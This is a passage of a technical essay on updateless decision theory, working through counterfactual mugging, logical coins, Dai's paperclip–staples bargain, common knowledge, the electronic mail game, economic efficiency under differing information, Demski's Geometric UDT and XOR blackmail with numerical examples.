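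Slepnev's argument does not depend on what Omega knew. Suppose Omega calculated the digit before it thought of the offer, but would still have paid a suitable program if the digit had been odd. By the AI's probabilities, a paying program is still worth $4,950, so the AI should write one. Under the rule, however, an agent that faces this Omega should refuse, because Omega knew the digit when it set its offer.

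The argument also leaves open whether the AI should avoid calculating the digit before it writes the program. If Omega examines only the finished program, the AI should calculate first, then write a program that pays if the digit is odd or one that refuses if it is even. This is worth $5,000 on average. But as *Doubts about Updatelessness* notes, Omega may instead ask what the AI would have written after finding that the digit was even. The AI then gets nothing by calculating first, just like the clever agent in Nesov's problem.

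Demski and colleagues study more generally when agents preserve their properties over time, which they call "tiling". Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability, seriously hindered earlier research on agents that had to prove their actions met certain criteria. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results for agents that maximize expected utility instead. An AI that updates on its calculations doesn't tile in Slepnev's problem, because it would write a successor that still pays after calculating the digit, which the AI itself wouldn't do.

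### Paperclips and staples

Slepnev's argument grew out of Wei Dai's bargain, in which a staples maximizer asks a paperclip maximizer to hand over control of the universe, which the paperclip maximizer won based on the millionth digit of pi. Before either knew the digit, they would have agreed to swap control, because each could then expect 5 × 10¹⁹ of the things it wanted, compared with only 5 × 10⁹ if the winner kept control. Once the digit is known to be odd, the paperclip maximizer gets 10¹⁰ paperclips by keeping control and none by handing it over.

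If the agents reason from what they both know now, the paperclip agent keeps control. If they reason from the ignorance they would have shared before calculating the digit, it hands control over. (The case for handing it over also assumes that the staples agent would have done the same on an even digit.)

Under the rule, we must also ask who is responding to the paperclip agent's policy. The staples agent in front of it has nothing to offer. Only a staples agent that controlled the universe could reward it, and such an agent would exist only in the impossible world where the digit is even. That agent would also have known its own digit. So the paperclip agent should keep control unless the two agents settled how they would treat each other before they calculated the digit. In Dai's story they had no chance to do this, because the paperclip agent wakes up already in control.

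Dai then asked about an agent that could change itself before calculating the digit, which led the defender of shared knowledge to doubt the case for keeping control. The defender later gave a new argument for keeping control. The 10²⁰ paperclips or staples can only go from the winner to the loser. A winner who doesn't know it has won may cooperate in case it turns out to be the loser, but a winner who knows has nothing to gain, and the loser has no leverage. The defender withdrew this conclusion too, in an edit to the same comment.

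Learning the digit reduces what each agent can expect, whatever the digit turns out to be. Before either agent calculates, each can expect 5 × 10¹⁹ from mutual cooperation. If they know they will both learn the digit and act on it, each can expect only 5 × 10⁹. "This doesn't sound right", the defender wrote. But Alice suffers the same loss if Bob expects her to act on her card. Dai's case is harder because the agent that would have returned the favour couldn't have existed.

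Another participant argued that about half of all logical coins fall each way, so an agent with reasonable beliefs about the Omegas it might meet should always cooperate, but admitted that bringing in other Omegas was cheating. The two eventually agreed that cooperation is right only to the extent that we can't isolate the case from others like it. A commenter on Slepnev's post similarly thought that the roles are presumably reversed in a great many other universes. If agents there decide in the same way, handing over control here goes with more paperclips there. This is a much better reason to cooperate because the extra paperclips are real, but it doesn't depend on what Omega says about pi.

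Dai asks how far we should take the staples agent's reasoning if it is right. For example, what deal would the paperclip agent have made if it hadn't known that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2? Under the rule, the agent can take 1 + 1 = 2 as given, because anyone able to make an offer about universes and digits of pi already knew it when they fixed the offer. One participant suggested stopping instead at the moment when an agent makes the most general commitment it can. For an AI, this would be roughly its programmer's state of knowledge. If the programmer knew the first digit of pi but not the millionth, the AI would set aside only the millionth. The two answers differ if the programmer and the other party know different digits.

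Dai also gives a more practical example, in which two people building an AI together have to agree on its goals. They don't know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it will achieve each person's goals, and Dai counts these as logical facts. They could fix the weight of each person's goals now, although the weights will probably look wrong once they know more. Or they could let the AI apply a bargaining formula later, when it knows more. If they followed the staples agent's reasoning, they would bargain as if they knew even less than they do. If neither person responds to what the other would have done in greater ignorance, the rule gives them no reason to do this, and they can compare the two arrangements using what they both know.

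### When the agent can calculate the forecast

The defender of shared knowledge said that Dai's problem felt similar to "agent simulates predictor", in which an agent also does badly because it takes too much information into account. The agent in that second problem has enough computing power to work out the predictor's forecast.

Demski gives a version in the comments on *Policy Alignment*. An AI can take half or all of the money in a box. Omega puts in $1,000 if it predicts that the AI will take half, and $10 otherwise. Omega's algorithm is fairly simple and quick, but it uses a stronger logic or a similar trick to predict the AI, which has more processing power. The AI already has a short proof of what Omega does.

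So the AI knows how much is in the box, and whatever the amount, it gets twice as much by taking everything as by taking half. Omega foresees that the AI will reason this way and puts in $10. The AI works out that the box contains $10, takes it all, and gets $490 less than an AI that would predictably take half.

Under the rule, the AI doesn't take Omega's forecast as given, even though it can calculate that forecast. A policy of taking half is worth $500 and one of taking everything is worth $10, so the AI should take half. A participant in Dai's thread thought the right choice was clearer here than in the bargain. That seems correct, because the AI gets the extra money in the real world, while the paperclip agent would get its reward only in an impossible one.

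Omega's ability to calculate matters more here than it did with the logical coin, because a policy can affect a forecast only if the predictor can work out what the policy is. If the AI chose its policy by a calculation so long that Omega couldn't foresee the result, the amount in the box wouldn't depend on that policy, and the AI might as well take everything. So an agent should set aside facts the other party had not calculated, but it can influence that party only through a policy the party could work out.

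Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) describes an agent that does roughly this. It uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor to an early stage f(n), such as log(n), and chooses the policy that looks best according to the probabilities at that stage. It then runs the inductor to a much later stage n and does what the policy prescribes given what it has learned by then. What the agent calculates between the two stages can affect its action but not its choice of policy.

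In Demski's model of the agent-simulates-predictor problem, a weaker predictor runs to stage g(n), before n, and fills a box if it expects the agent to take only that box. The agent should choose its policy at a stage early enough for the predictor to reproduce the choice. The agent doesn't yet know the forecast, but it can see that the forecast depends on its policy, so it chooses to take one box. If the predictor requires only a 95% probability of one-boxing, the agent can one-box slightly more than 95% of the time and take both boxes otherwise. With the usual $1,000 in the smaller box, this adds just under $50 on average.

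The same agent pays in counterfactual mugging if the digit is too hard for it to calculate by stage f(n). A slower-growing f can make it pay on easier digits too, because it commits to a policy earlier. But its beliefs are then cruder, and it has to take crazier possibilities seriously. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it works only if the agent chooses its policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns the facts it needs to ignore.

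An agent can start with too much knowledge or too little. If its starting knowledge includes a proof of the forecast, no policy will seem to change the forecast, and the agent will take everything in the box. If it starts with almost no knowledge, it won't understand the problem well enough to compare policies. Stuart Armstrong asked whether an agent could look for muggings at the beginning and decide immediately how to respond. Demski replied that the agent's first beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognize such situations or to choose sensibly in them.

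Richard Ngo proposed adding another stage, at which a still earlier version of the agent would decide how to use the later ones. Martín Soto replied that extra stages give more protection against learning too much, but also lead the earliest version to make more silly decisions. He considers the problem unsolvable in general. To find the right stage, an agent must already know which information it wants to use, and it can know this only if it has thought about it at length or started with a lucky prior. He agrees with Demski that we have to look at the beliefs and situations humans actually have.

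In another of Demski's cases, stopping early may not help. Someone creates an agent to plant flowers, but runs its program only after checking that it predictably will. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It has to choose its policy before it works out that it exists, but if it starts out with axioms about itself or data from its senses, it may know this from the beginning. Under the rule, it should set aside the fact that it exists, because the creator couldn't assume this while checking the program. To do so, it has to remove that fact from its starting knowledge, as Demski's other AI would have to remove a digit of pi.

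The rule does suggest that under Demski's method, the agent should choose its policy while the predictor can still follow its reasoning. But the agent's beliefs may be poor at that point. If the predictor is very weak, g(n) may come so early that the agent doesn't yet understand what the boxes are for. It could think for longer and then adopt a policy simple enough for the predictor to foresee, such as taking half regardless of what it learns. During that extra time, though, it could calculate the forecast from a full description of the predictor, and it would have to avoid relying on that forecast.

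## Several parties who know different things

In the cases so far, the agent had to consider only one party's information at a time, but two parties who know different things can respond to the same decision. Suppose a fair coin comes up tails and Party 1 asks you for $100. Before the toss, Party 1 committed to paying you $10,000 on heads if you would pay the $100 on tails. Party 2 decided what to do after seeing the coin land tails, and it will give you $1,000 if it predicts that you will refuse Party 1. Had it seen heads, it would have done nothing. Both parties predict perfectly, and you know all this when you decide.

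| Information you take as given | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1's: the coin was fair | $4,950 | $500 |
| Party 2's: the coin came up tails | −$100 | $1,000 |

You should pay if you apply the rule to Party 1 and refuse if you apply it to Party 2, but you can't do both.

The proof that compared the rule with the full prior gives one reason to use Party 1's information. It required that what happens in one of a party's cells not depend on what the agent would do in another. Party 1 couldn't tell heads from tails when it committed itself, so both are in a single cell and the condition holds. Party 2 could tell them apart, so the condition fails, because what the agent receives on heads depends on what it would do on tails. An agent that uses Party 1's information averages $4,950 per toss, compared with $500 if it uses Party 2's.

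However, refusing is more tempting here than in ordinary counterfactual mugging. Once the coin has come up tails, paying leaves the agent $1,100 worse off rather than $100, and Party 2 has the money ready. Anyone who thought the agent should refuse to pay Omega the $100 will favor refusing even more strongly here. Someone who accepts the rule still has to decide how to apply it to both parties at once. The example and the four repairs that follow are reconstructions.

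### Four ways to combine the parties

Treating the two dealings separately doesn't work here, because both parties respond to the same act. It would work if each party responded to a different part of your policy. Alice could bet on her card with a stranger while hiding it from Bob, because neither Bob nor the stranger responded to what she did with the other. Similarly, if Party 2 responded only to whether you would lend it your umbrella, you could pay Party 1 and still earn Party 2's gift.

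If you value each dealing using the relevant party's information and add up the results, you give Party 2's gift twice the weight it should have. Paying gains you $4,950 in the dealing with Party 1, averaged over heads and tails, while refusing gains you $1,000 in the dealing with Party 2, assuming tails. With these figures you still pay. But if the gift were $6,000, you would refuse and average $3,000 instead of $4,950.

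The second repair is to take as given only the information the parties share. Party 1 didn't know the result when it committed, so you judge both policies as if the coin could still land heads or tails. If Party 2's gift is G dollars, refusing has an expected value of G/2, and paying is better if G is below $9,900.

Using pooled information, which is everything that at least one party knows, leads to the opposite answer. Party 2 knew that the coin had come up tails, so you take tails as given and refuse. You would refuse even if Party 2's gift were one cent, and lose almost $4,950 on average for that cent.

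Finally, you could go back to your full prior. It includes both results of the toss, so you again pay if the gift is below $9,900, as long as nothing else in your prior rewards or punishes your answer. Beings like Nomega could change this conclusion, because you no longer assume that you have met Party 1.

| Method | You refuse if Party 2's gift is above |
|---|---|
| Add up the separate dealings | $4,950 |
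| Shared information | $9,900 |
| Pooled information | Any gift, or none |
| Full prior | $9,900, if no other beings matter |

Pooling the parties' knowledge would be right if they had told each other what they knew before they fixed their responses. But then Party 1 would also have known about the coin, and applying the rule to either party would give the same answer. If they didn't talk, pooling attributes knowledge to Party 1 that it didn't have.

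### What it takes to share a fact

The standard definition of shared information, or common knowledge, comes from *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976). Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. An event becomes common knowledge between them if both are present when it happens and see each other there.

Aumann also gives an equivalent definition that uses the information cells. The shared cell contains the actual situation, every situation the first person can't tell apart from it, every situation the second person can't tell apart from any of those, and so on, alternating between the two people until there is nothing left to add. An event is common knowledge if it happens in every situation in the shared cell.

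One of Aumann's examples shows how this differs from a fact that everybody merely knows. There are four equally likely situations, numbered 1 to 4. The first person can tell only whether the situation is one of the first two or one of the last two. The second person can tell only whether it is number 4. If it is number 1, both people know that it isn't number 4. But the second person thinks it might be number 3, in which case the first person couldn't rule out number 4. So the shared cell contains all four situations, and an agent that went by shared information could not rule out number 4.

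The definition extends to any number of parties. Let Cᵢ(ω) be party i's cell in situation ω. If ω is the actual situation, the pooled cell is the overlap

C₁(ω) ∩ C₂(ω) ∩ … ∩ Cₙ(ω).

The shared cell is the smallest set that contains ω and, for every situation in it, each party's whole cell for that situation. If another party joins, the overlap shrinks or stays the same because its situations must also be in the new party's cell, while the shared cell grows or stays the same because it must also contain the new party's whole cell for every situation in it.

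So adding parties can only reduce the shared information, which moves the agent towards judging policies by its full prior. Pooling moves it the other way. If the agent knows everything the parties knew, each new party can bring the pooled information closer to the agent's own, and once the two are the same the agent is updating in the ordinary way. (If the parties between them know something the agent doesn't, the agent can't take their pooled information as given at all.)

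Adding a third party shows how this could change your decision. Suppose a trust will give you $600 if you are someone who would refuse Party 1, whether or not Party 1 turns up. Its founder fixed the terms before anyone knew whether Party 1 would make its offer, which seemed to have a one-in-ten chance. Party 2 appears only if Party 1 does. If you could take Party 1's offer as given, paying would be worth $4,950 and refusing would be worth $500 + $600 = $1,100. But the trust's founder didn't know about the offer, so you no longer share that fact with all the parties. Paying is now worth 0.1 × $4,950 = $495 and refusing is worth 0.1 × $500 + $600 = $650, so you should refuse.

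This result is the same as under the full prior, and it depends on the one-in-ten estimate. Under the rule, an agent facing Omega alone could ignore how likely it had been to meet Omega, but it can't when the trust is also involved. Unlike Nomega, the trust is part of the agent's actual situation and responds to its policy, so the agent has no obvious reason to leave it out.

Parties that don't respond to your policy affect the two methods differently. Suppose a passer-by saw the coin land and did nothing. If you pool everyone's information, the passer-by's knowledge makes you take tails as given and refuse Party 1, which costs you $4,950 on average in the ordinary mugging. If you use shared information, including a passer-by who knows nothing makes the shared cell larger and the calculation longer, but doesn't change the best policy as long as the smaller cell already met the two conditions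 of the earlier proof. This is a good reason to prefer shared information when it is unclear who belongs on the list.

### Whether the parties have one prior

Aumann used his definition to prove that if two people start with the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. His proof averages each person's probability over the shared cell. If the first person's probability is q₁ throughout that cell, the average is also q₁. Likewise, the second person's average is q₂. Because the two people share a prior, both averages equal the event's prior probability given the shared cell, so q₁ = q₂.

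In the coin example, Party 1 thinks the probability of tails is one half and Party 2 thinks it is 1. If they have the same prior, they can't have common knowledge of these probabilities. If Party 2 had credibly announced its probability before Party 1 committed, Party 1 would have become certain of tails too. This would have removed the conflict between their information, but only because Party 1 could no longer have offered you a gamble on the coin.

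People who know each other's probabilities can still disagree if those probabilities aren't common knowledge. In the example with four situations, the first person assigns a probability of one half to the actual situation being number 1 or number 4, and the second person assigns one third. Each knows the other's probability, but the second person can't be sure that the first knows the second's.

The theorem assumes that both people have the same prior. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people who have always had the same information should assign the same probabilities. Aumann notes that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly, though he adds that this may be because they suspect each other of systematic errors.

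*Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) gives a test for whether two parties could have started from the same prior. They could have only if some weighted average of the probabilities the first party might hold after learning its private facts equals some weighted average of those the second might hold after learning its own. Equivalently, there must be no bet that one party would consider favourable and the other unfavourable, whatever each learned.

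For example, suppose you will end up assigning heads a probability of either 0.6 or 0.8, and Party 1 will end up at either 0.3 or 0.5. Whichever probabilities you each reach, you will expect a bet that wins $45 on heads and loses $55 on tails to gain at least $5, and Party 1 will expect it to lose at least $5. No common prior could have led to these beliefs. If Party 1's possible probabilities were 0.3 and 0.7 instead, you could both have started at 0.65.

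You don't need a common prior to use the rule, because you weight the outcomes by your own probabilities. But suppose you and Party 1 want to settle a dispute by asking what you would both have agreed to before either of you learned anything. If your beliefs couldn't have come from a common prior, you have no shared prior to go back to, and you may disagree about the best policy even before either of you learns anything.

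### The electronic mail game

It is hard to make a fact common knowledge if people can communicate only through a channel that sometimes fails. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, shows that this can matter even when failures are very rare. His two players, called Lizzi and Joanna in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, must each choose A or B. The right choice for both is A with probability 0.51 and B with probability 0.49.

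The payoffs here are illustrative. If both players make the right choice, each gets $2, and if both make the wrong one, they get nothing. If they choose differently, the one who chose B loses $4 and the other gets $1. So B is risky unless a player is confident that the other will choose it too.

Only Lizzi learns which choice is right. If it is B, her computer sends Joanna a message. Joanna's computer automatically confirms that it arrived, Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. The exchange ends when a message gets lost, which happens to each message with a small probability ε. Each player can see how many messages her own computer has sent.

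If A is right, Lizzi's computer sends nothing, and Lizzi chooses A because it is better for her whatever Joanna does. If Joanna gets no message, either A is right (probability 0.51) or B is right and the message got lost (probability only 0.49ε), so Joanna chooses A as well.

Now suppose B is right and Lizzi's computer has sent one message but received no confirmation. Either her message got lost, with probability ε, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The first is slightly more likely, and if it happened, Joanna has heard nothing and chooses A. Lizzi therefore thinks it more likely than not that Joanna will choose A. Choosing B would be worth less than ½ × (−$4) + ½ × $2 = −$1 on average, and choosing A can't lose her anything, so she chooses A even though she knows that B is right.

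Joanna is in the same position if her computer has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more. She thinks her confirmation probably got lost, in which case Lizzi will choose A, so Joanna chooses A too. The same argument applies after any number of messages. After a hundred, both players know that B is right, each knows that the other knows, and so on for many more levels, but they still choose A. They average 0.51 × $2 = $1.02 each. If the right choice were common knowledge, they could always make it and get $2 each.

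Rubinstein concludes that a large finite number of these layers of knowledge can be very different from common knowledge. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of the game, finds that the result still holds with more realistic timing, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. The second finding is relevant to an agent dealing with several parties, since they may never all have been in one place.

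An agent that relies on shared information usually has an easier task than Lizzi and Joanna, even though facts that everybody knows will often fail to qualify as shared. Suppose that, if the coin comes up tails, Party 2 e-mails the result to Party 1 before Party 1 commits itself, and the message has a 1% chance of getting lost. You can see whether it arrived. Party 1 always claims that it would have paid you $10,000 on heads. If the coin comes up heads, Party 1 receives no message, so it can't rule out that the coin came up tails and the message got lost. It pays you if you would have paid the $100 in that case.

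If the message arrives on tails, you, Party 1 and Party 2 all know the result, but it isn't common knowledge, because Party 2 doesn't know whether Party 1 got the message. You therefore compare policies across heads and tails. The best policy is to pay only if the message got lost. You then get $10,000 on heads, lose $100 in the rare case of a lost message, and get Party 2's $1,000 otherwise. The average is

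0.5 × 10,000 − 0.005 × 100 + 0.495 × 1,000 = $5,494.50,

compared with $4,950 for always paying. So you refuse when the message arrives, which is also what you would have done if you had simply taken tails as given.

Lizzi and Joanna do badly because each needs to match what the other is doing at that moment, and neither can be confident enough of what that is. You only need Party 1 to predict you correctly, and your policy can depend on the message. Lack of common knowledge makes your calculation longer here, but doesn't cost you money. It would cost you money if several agents had to choose the same policy independently, as Dai's paperclip and staples agents do.

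### Deals made before and after learning the facts

Economists have studied a related problem, in which people can benefit from a deal only if they make it before they learn more. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) distinguishes foreknowledge, such as a correct forecast of next year's weather, from discovery of a fact that would stay hidden unless someone looked for it. One of Hirshleifer's examples of a possible discovery is the millionth digit of pi, which Dai's agents later bargained over.

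In Hirshleifer's main example, everyone starts with the same endowment of corn, including claims to 200 units next year if state *a* happens and 80 units if state *b* happens. State *a* has probability 0.6. Someone who secretly learns that state *a* will happen can sell their claims for state *b*, which they know will be worthless, and buy about 133 more units for state *a*. But if everybody learns this, prices adjust immediately and everyone ends up with what they already had, so the forecast is worthless to the community.

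A public forecast can even be harmful if people start with different resources. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and one farmer will harvest 200 bushels in a wet year and 50 in a dry one, while another will harvest 50 in a wet year and 200 in a dry one. If they agree in advance to share equally, each is certain to have 125 bushels. If they hear a reliable forecast first, the farmer who will harvest 200 bushels has no reason to share.

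Suppose each farmer's utility is the square root of the harvest, so that avoiding a bad year matters more than having a very good one. An equal chance of 200 or 50 bushels is then as good as 112.5 for certain. Each farmer would give up as much as 12.5 bushels to keep the forecaster quiet until they had made their agreement. Hirshleifer shows the same for a whole market, where a community of risk-averse people would pay an informed outsider not to reveal which state will happen until they have traded.

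He adds two qualifications. If people have already traded when the forecast arrives, it no longer threatens their insurance, so they have no such reason to suppress it. If they can use the forecast to produce more, for example by planting a different crop, the gain may outweigh the added risk.

If you pool the parties' information before comparing policies, you treat the gamble as if someone had announced the result before Party 1 made its offer. This destroys the gamble's value, much as an early forecast destroys the value of the farmers' insurance. But you can set a result aside when comparing policies and still act on it later, just as a farmer can agree to share the harvest and still plant whichever crop suits the forecast.

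The farmers benefit from sharing because they are risk-averse. If they cared only about their average harvest, each would expect 125 bushels with or without the agreement, and the forecast would do no harm. You, however, would lose by refusing Party 1 even if you cared only about averages, because Party 1 offers $10,000 against your $100.

The stage at which one judges an agreement also matters. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six meanings of efficiency. These differ in the stage at which one assesses people's welfare and in whether one accounts for people's incentives, such as the temptation to lie about their private information. Economists call the stage *ex ante* if no one has learned any private facts yet, *interim* if each person knows only their own, and *ex post* if everything is known.

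The agreement to share the harvest makes both farmers better off ex ante, but it makes one of them worse off ex post. Judging a policy by the full prior resembles the ex ante assessment. Ordinary updating resembles the stage in between, where each person goes by their own information. Pooling information resembles the ex post assessment if the parties together know everything relevant.

In *Efficiency and incentive compatibility in differential information economies*, Hahn and Yannelis define efficiency separately for people who trade on their own private information, on common knowledge, and on pooled information. This distinction is even closer to the repairs. So economists also have several standards to choose from when people know different things, and an agreement can meet one but not another.

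A result by Holmstrom and Myerson supports using shared information. *Common Certainty and Efficiency with Incomplete Information*, a later paper that extends the result, describes it as showing that one can tell whether a decision rule is efficient by checking only events that are common knowledge, provided the rule gives people no reason to lie. This closely resembles the earlier proof, where we could also judge policies separately within each shared cell without losing anything. But Holmstrom and Myerson's result concerns whether everyone could be made better off, while the proof concerns how other parties respond to one agent's policy.

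They also give an example of a decision rule that is efficient, allowing for incentives, but that everyone might vote to replace after learning their private facts. They call a rule durable if it can survive such a vote, and prove that some rules are both efficient and durable. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, also studies how the limits of contracting depend on whether people commit to a procedure before or after they observe their private information.

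### Doing without a contract

All these comparisons help an agent work out which policy it would have wanted before it learned the facts, but they don't show that it should follow that policy now. If the farmers signed an enforceable contract before the forecast, the farmer with 200 bushels has to hand over 75, whatever either would now prefer. Without such a contract, economic efficiency gives that farmer no selfish reason to hand anything over.

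Prediction can sometimes replace a contract. Suppose the farmers could predict each other accurately, and each decided before the forecast to share in a good year only if the other would have shared had the year gone the other way. Under the rule, the lucky farmer should now hand over the 75 bushels, because the other farmer's response depended on this policy and that farmer chose it before knowing the weather. With square-root utility, sharing gives each farmer an expected utility of about 11.2, compared with about 10.6 for refusing.

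If the farmers decided how to treat each other only after hearing the forecast, the lucky one should keep everything, because by then the unlucky one has nothing to offer and knows it. An ex ante standard still favours the agreement, but neither farmer's response depended on what the other would do while they were both ignorant.

A contract also lets people benefit from a deal when they can't predict each other, because a farmer who can't tell honest neighbours from dishonest ones can still rely on a court. The rule, however, gives the lucky farmer no reason to share with a neighbour who would have behaved the same way whatever the farmer's policy. So the economics still applies to which agreements are valuable and when information destroys them, but a response rule that depends on the agent's policy has to replace contract enforcement.

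Common knowledge is not always desirable in a negotiation. The survey *Common Knowledge and Interactive Behaviors* (2000) argues that common knowledge is essential for solving coordination problems but can be harmful when people's interests conflict. If one side is stronger, common knowledge may help some players and hurt the rest. An agent looking for shared information should therefore find out what the parties actually shared when they fixed their responses, even if they would have preferred to share more or less.

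### Bargaining instead of averaging

An agent that doesn't want to choose one party's information could try to find a compromise. In Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025), an updateless agent treats its choice of policy as a bargain. The bargainers are the agent's own hypotheses about the world, not other people. The fallback, which applies if they can't agree, is the policy that an ordinary updating agent would follow. The agent then picks the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback:

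∏ₕ (E[U | f, h] − E[U | fallback, h]),

where f is a policy and h ranges over the hypotheses. This is known as the Nash bargaining solution.

Demski's example is an AI that thinks humans are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and will find out which within seconds of being switched on. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Under each hypothesis, the same values also apply to what the AI would have made if the other hypothesis were true. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". Always making rainbows is therefore worth 200 if humans value rainbows and nothing otherwise, or 100 on average. Making whatever humans turn out to value is worth only 95 on average, so an ordinary updateless AI will make rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies.

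With Demski's method, the AI makes puppies in that case. The updating policy already scores 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis, and neither score can rise unless the other falls. A commenter thought the AI should always make rainbows, since all universes matter equally under both hypotheses and rainbows are easier to make. Demski agreed that this would be right if the equal odds described what people want. But if the odds describe uncertainty about what people value, he thinks the AI shouldn't risk completely ignoring their true values to get a higher average.

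We can apply the same method to the two parties, with heads and tails as the hypotheses. An updating agent refuses on tails, so the fallback is worth nothing on heads and $1,000 on tails. Compared with this fallback, paying gains $10,000 on heads but loses $1,100 on tails. The agent refuses because paying is worse under the tails hypothesis. It refuses in ordinary counterfactual mugging for the same reason, since paying loses $100 on tails. In the symmetric version, an agent that pays on both sides always ends up with $9,900. Paying is then better under both hypotheses, so the agent pays.

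In Demski's earlier sketch of Omega's weekly visits, the agent paid twice, because a $200 loss on tails could be traded for a large gain on heads. The newer method requires the agent to do at least as well under each hypothesis as it would have done by updating.

Whether the agent pays also depends on how finely it divides its hypotheses. If "the coin is fair" is a single hypothesis covering both results, paying is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth $500, so the agent pays. But deciding whether to treat heads and tails as separate parties in the bargaining is very similar to the original problem of deciding whether to take the coin's result as given. Demski suggests giving each hypothesis a weight based on its probability, partly to make the solution depend less on this division, but that doesn't help here because no positive weight turns a loss on tails into a gain.

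One could instead make the two parties' valuations bargain. Suppose you can pay with probability x and both parties adjust their payments in proportion. By Party 1's information, your policy is worth 500 + 4,450x dollars, and by Party 2's it is worth 1,000 − 1,100x. If the fallback is refusing, Party 2's valuation can only go down, so you refuse. If the fallback is the worst result by each valuation, you maximize

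4,450x × 1,100(1 − x),

which gives x = ½. But you would also pay half the time if Party 2's gift were $1 or $9,000, because changing the gift only multiplies this product by a constant as long as the gift stays below $9,900. (Above that, both valuations favour refusing.) With a gift of $1,000, you average $2,725, which is $2,225 less than you would get by always paying.

More parties would make this worse. Demski notes that if two hypotheses have exactly opposite preferences, any policy that leaves neither worse off gives both a gain of zero, so the product of the gains is also zero. The method then gives the fallback the same score as a policy that helps every other hypothesis at no expense to these two. He suggests finding a "winning coalition" of hypotheses and satisfying only those, but someone would have to decide which hypotheses belong to it. A commenter also pointed out that the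 product of two losses is positive, so the agent must first exclude policies that leave any hypothesis worse off than the fallback.

Demski's method is useful for an agent that doesn't trust its prior and wants to guarantee a minimum payoff under each hypothesis. It is less useful for weighing Party 1 against Party 2, because you have good reason to think the coin was fair and you know exactly how both parties respond. So you can calculate the average directly and pay if the gift is below $9,900.

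## When the other party knows more, hides what it knows or chooses not to know

You knew everything that Party 1 and Party 2 knew, so you could take either party's information as given. The agent in XOR blackmail can't do this, because the other party knows something important that she doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares take the puzzle from Soares and Fallenstein. An agent hears a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts what she would do if she received a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if the agent has termites or would pay, but not both (the meaning of "XOR" in logic). The letter explains all this to her.

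Suppose the chance of termites is 1%.

| Her policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | Letter comes, she pays $1,000 | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | No letter, she loses nothing | Letter comes, she loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

She doesn't know whether she has termites, so she can't take the predictor's knowledge as given, and condition (i) fails. She has to average over the two things the predictor might know, using her own probabilities, as the hitchhiker did when the driver misjudged the chance of an emergency.

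In this case, refusing saves her $1,000 if the house is clean and makes no difference if it has termites, so it is the better policy at any probability of termites below 100%. But suppose the predictor instead writes to everybody who would pay, and secretly treats any of their houses that have termites. Paying then costs $1,000 whether or not the house has termites, while refusing costs nothing without termites and $1,000,000 with them. Refusing is now better if the predictor knows the house is clean, and paying is better if it knows the house has termites, so she should pay if the chance of termites is above 0.1%.

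### What the letter tells her

In the original puzzle, an evidential decision theorist who receives the letter pays, because she reasons that she has termites if and only if she refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the letter is always good news for someone who pays and bad news for someone who refuses, but doesn't affect whether anyone has termites. They add that perfect self-knowledge doesn't help her, since she pays even if she already knows that she will.

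Joe Carlsmith, who has some sympathy for evidential decision theory, finds this counterexample the most damaging. He imagines the predictor trying the trick every day. Someone who pays gets many letters, but would get few if she stopped paying. With a 1% chance of termites, the letter reaches 99% of people who pay and 1% of people who refuse. Whether it arrives depends on her policy, so under the rule she can't take its arrival as given when choosing a policy.

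She can still learn from the letter. Suppose she learns about the predictor only if the letter comes, and that calling an exterminator immediately would prevent $400,000 of the damage. If her policy is to refuse, the letter proves that she has termites, so she should keep her $1,000 and make the call. Her average cost falls to 0.01 × $600,000 = $6,000. Someone with a policy of paying would get no letter when she had termites, so she would have no warning.

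Carlsmith also describes a more aggressive predictor that sends the agent a letter every year, regardless of what she would do. It infests her house with termites if it forecasts that she will refuse to pay, and otherwise leaves the house alone. A causal decision theorist ignores the letter because her house is already either clean or infested, so she gets termites every year. Under the rule, the agent pays, because the predictor made its forecast before it decided whether to infest the house. Paying costs her $1,000 a year, and refusing costs her $1,000,000.

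But if the predictor wants money and targets only people who would pay, the agent should refuse, for the same reason that an agent should refuse to pay the researcher with the computer virus. Carlsmith avoids this complication by supposing that the predictor simply enjoys putting people in strange situations. So the agent needs to know both what the predictor knew about termites and whether it would still have tried the scheme on someone who refuses.

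### An Omega that may be lying

The termite predictor keeps its knowledge to itself but never lies, and neither does Omega in Nesov's original post on LessWrong. Suppose we drop the assumption of honesty from counterfactual mugging. With probability h, Omega is honest and makes the usual offer, fixed before it tosses a fair coin. Otherwise it is a cheat, which always claims that the coin came up tails, always asks for $100 and never pays anybody. Judged before anyone asks, a policy of paying is worth

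4,950h − 100(1 − h) = 5,050h − 100

dollars, which is positive if h is above 100/5,050, or about 0.0198. The calculation is the same as for an Omega that might search for an even digit of pi. The threshold is low because the prize is so large: an honest Omega's offer is worth $4,950, enough to cover the losses to 49 cheats.

Once Omega asks for the money, however, it is less likely to be honest. An honest Omega asks only if the coin comes up tails, while a cheat always asks, so the probability of honesty falls from h to

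(h/2) / (h/2 + 1 − h) = h/(2 − h).

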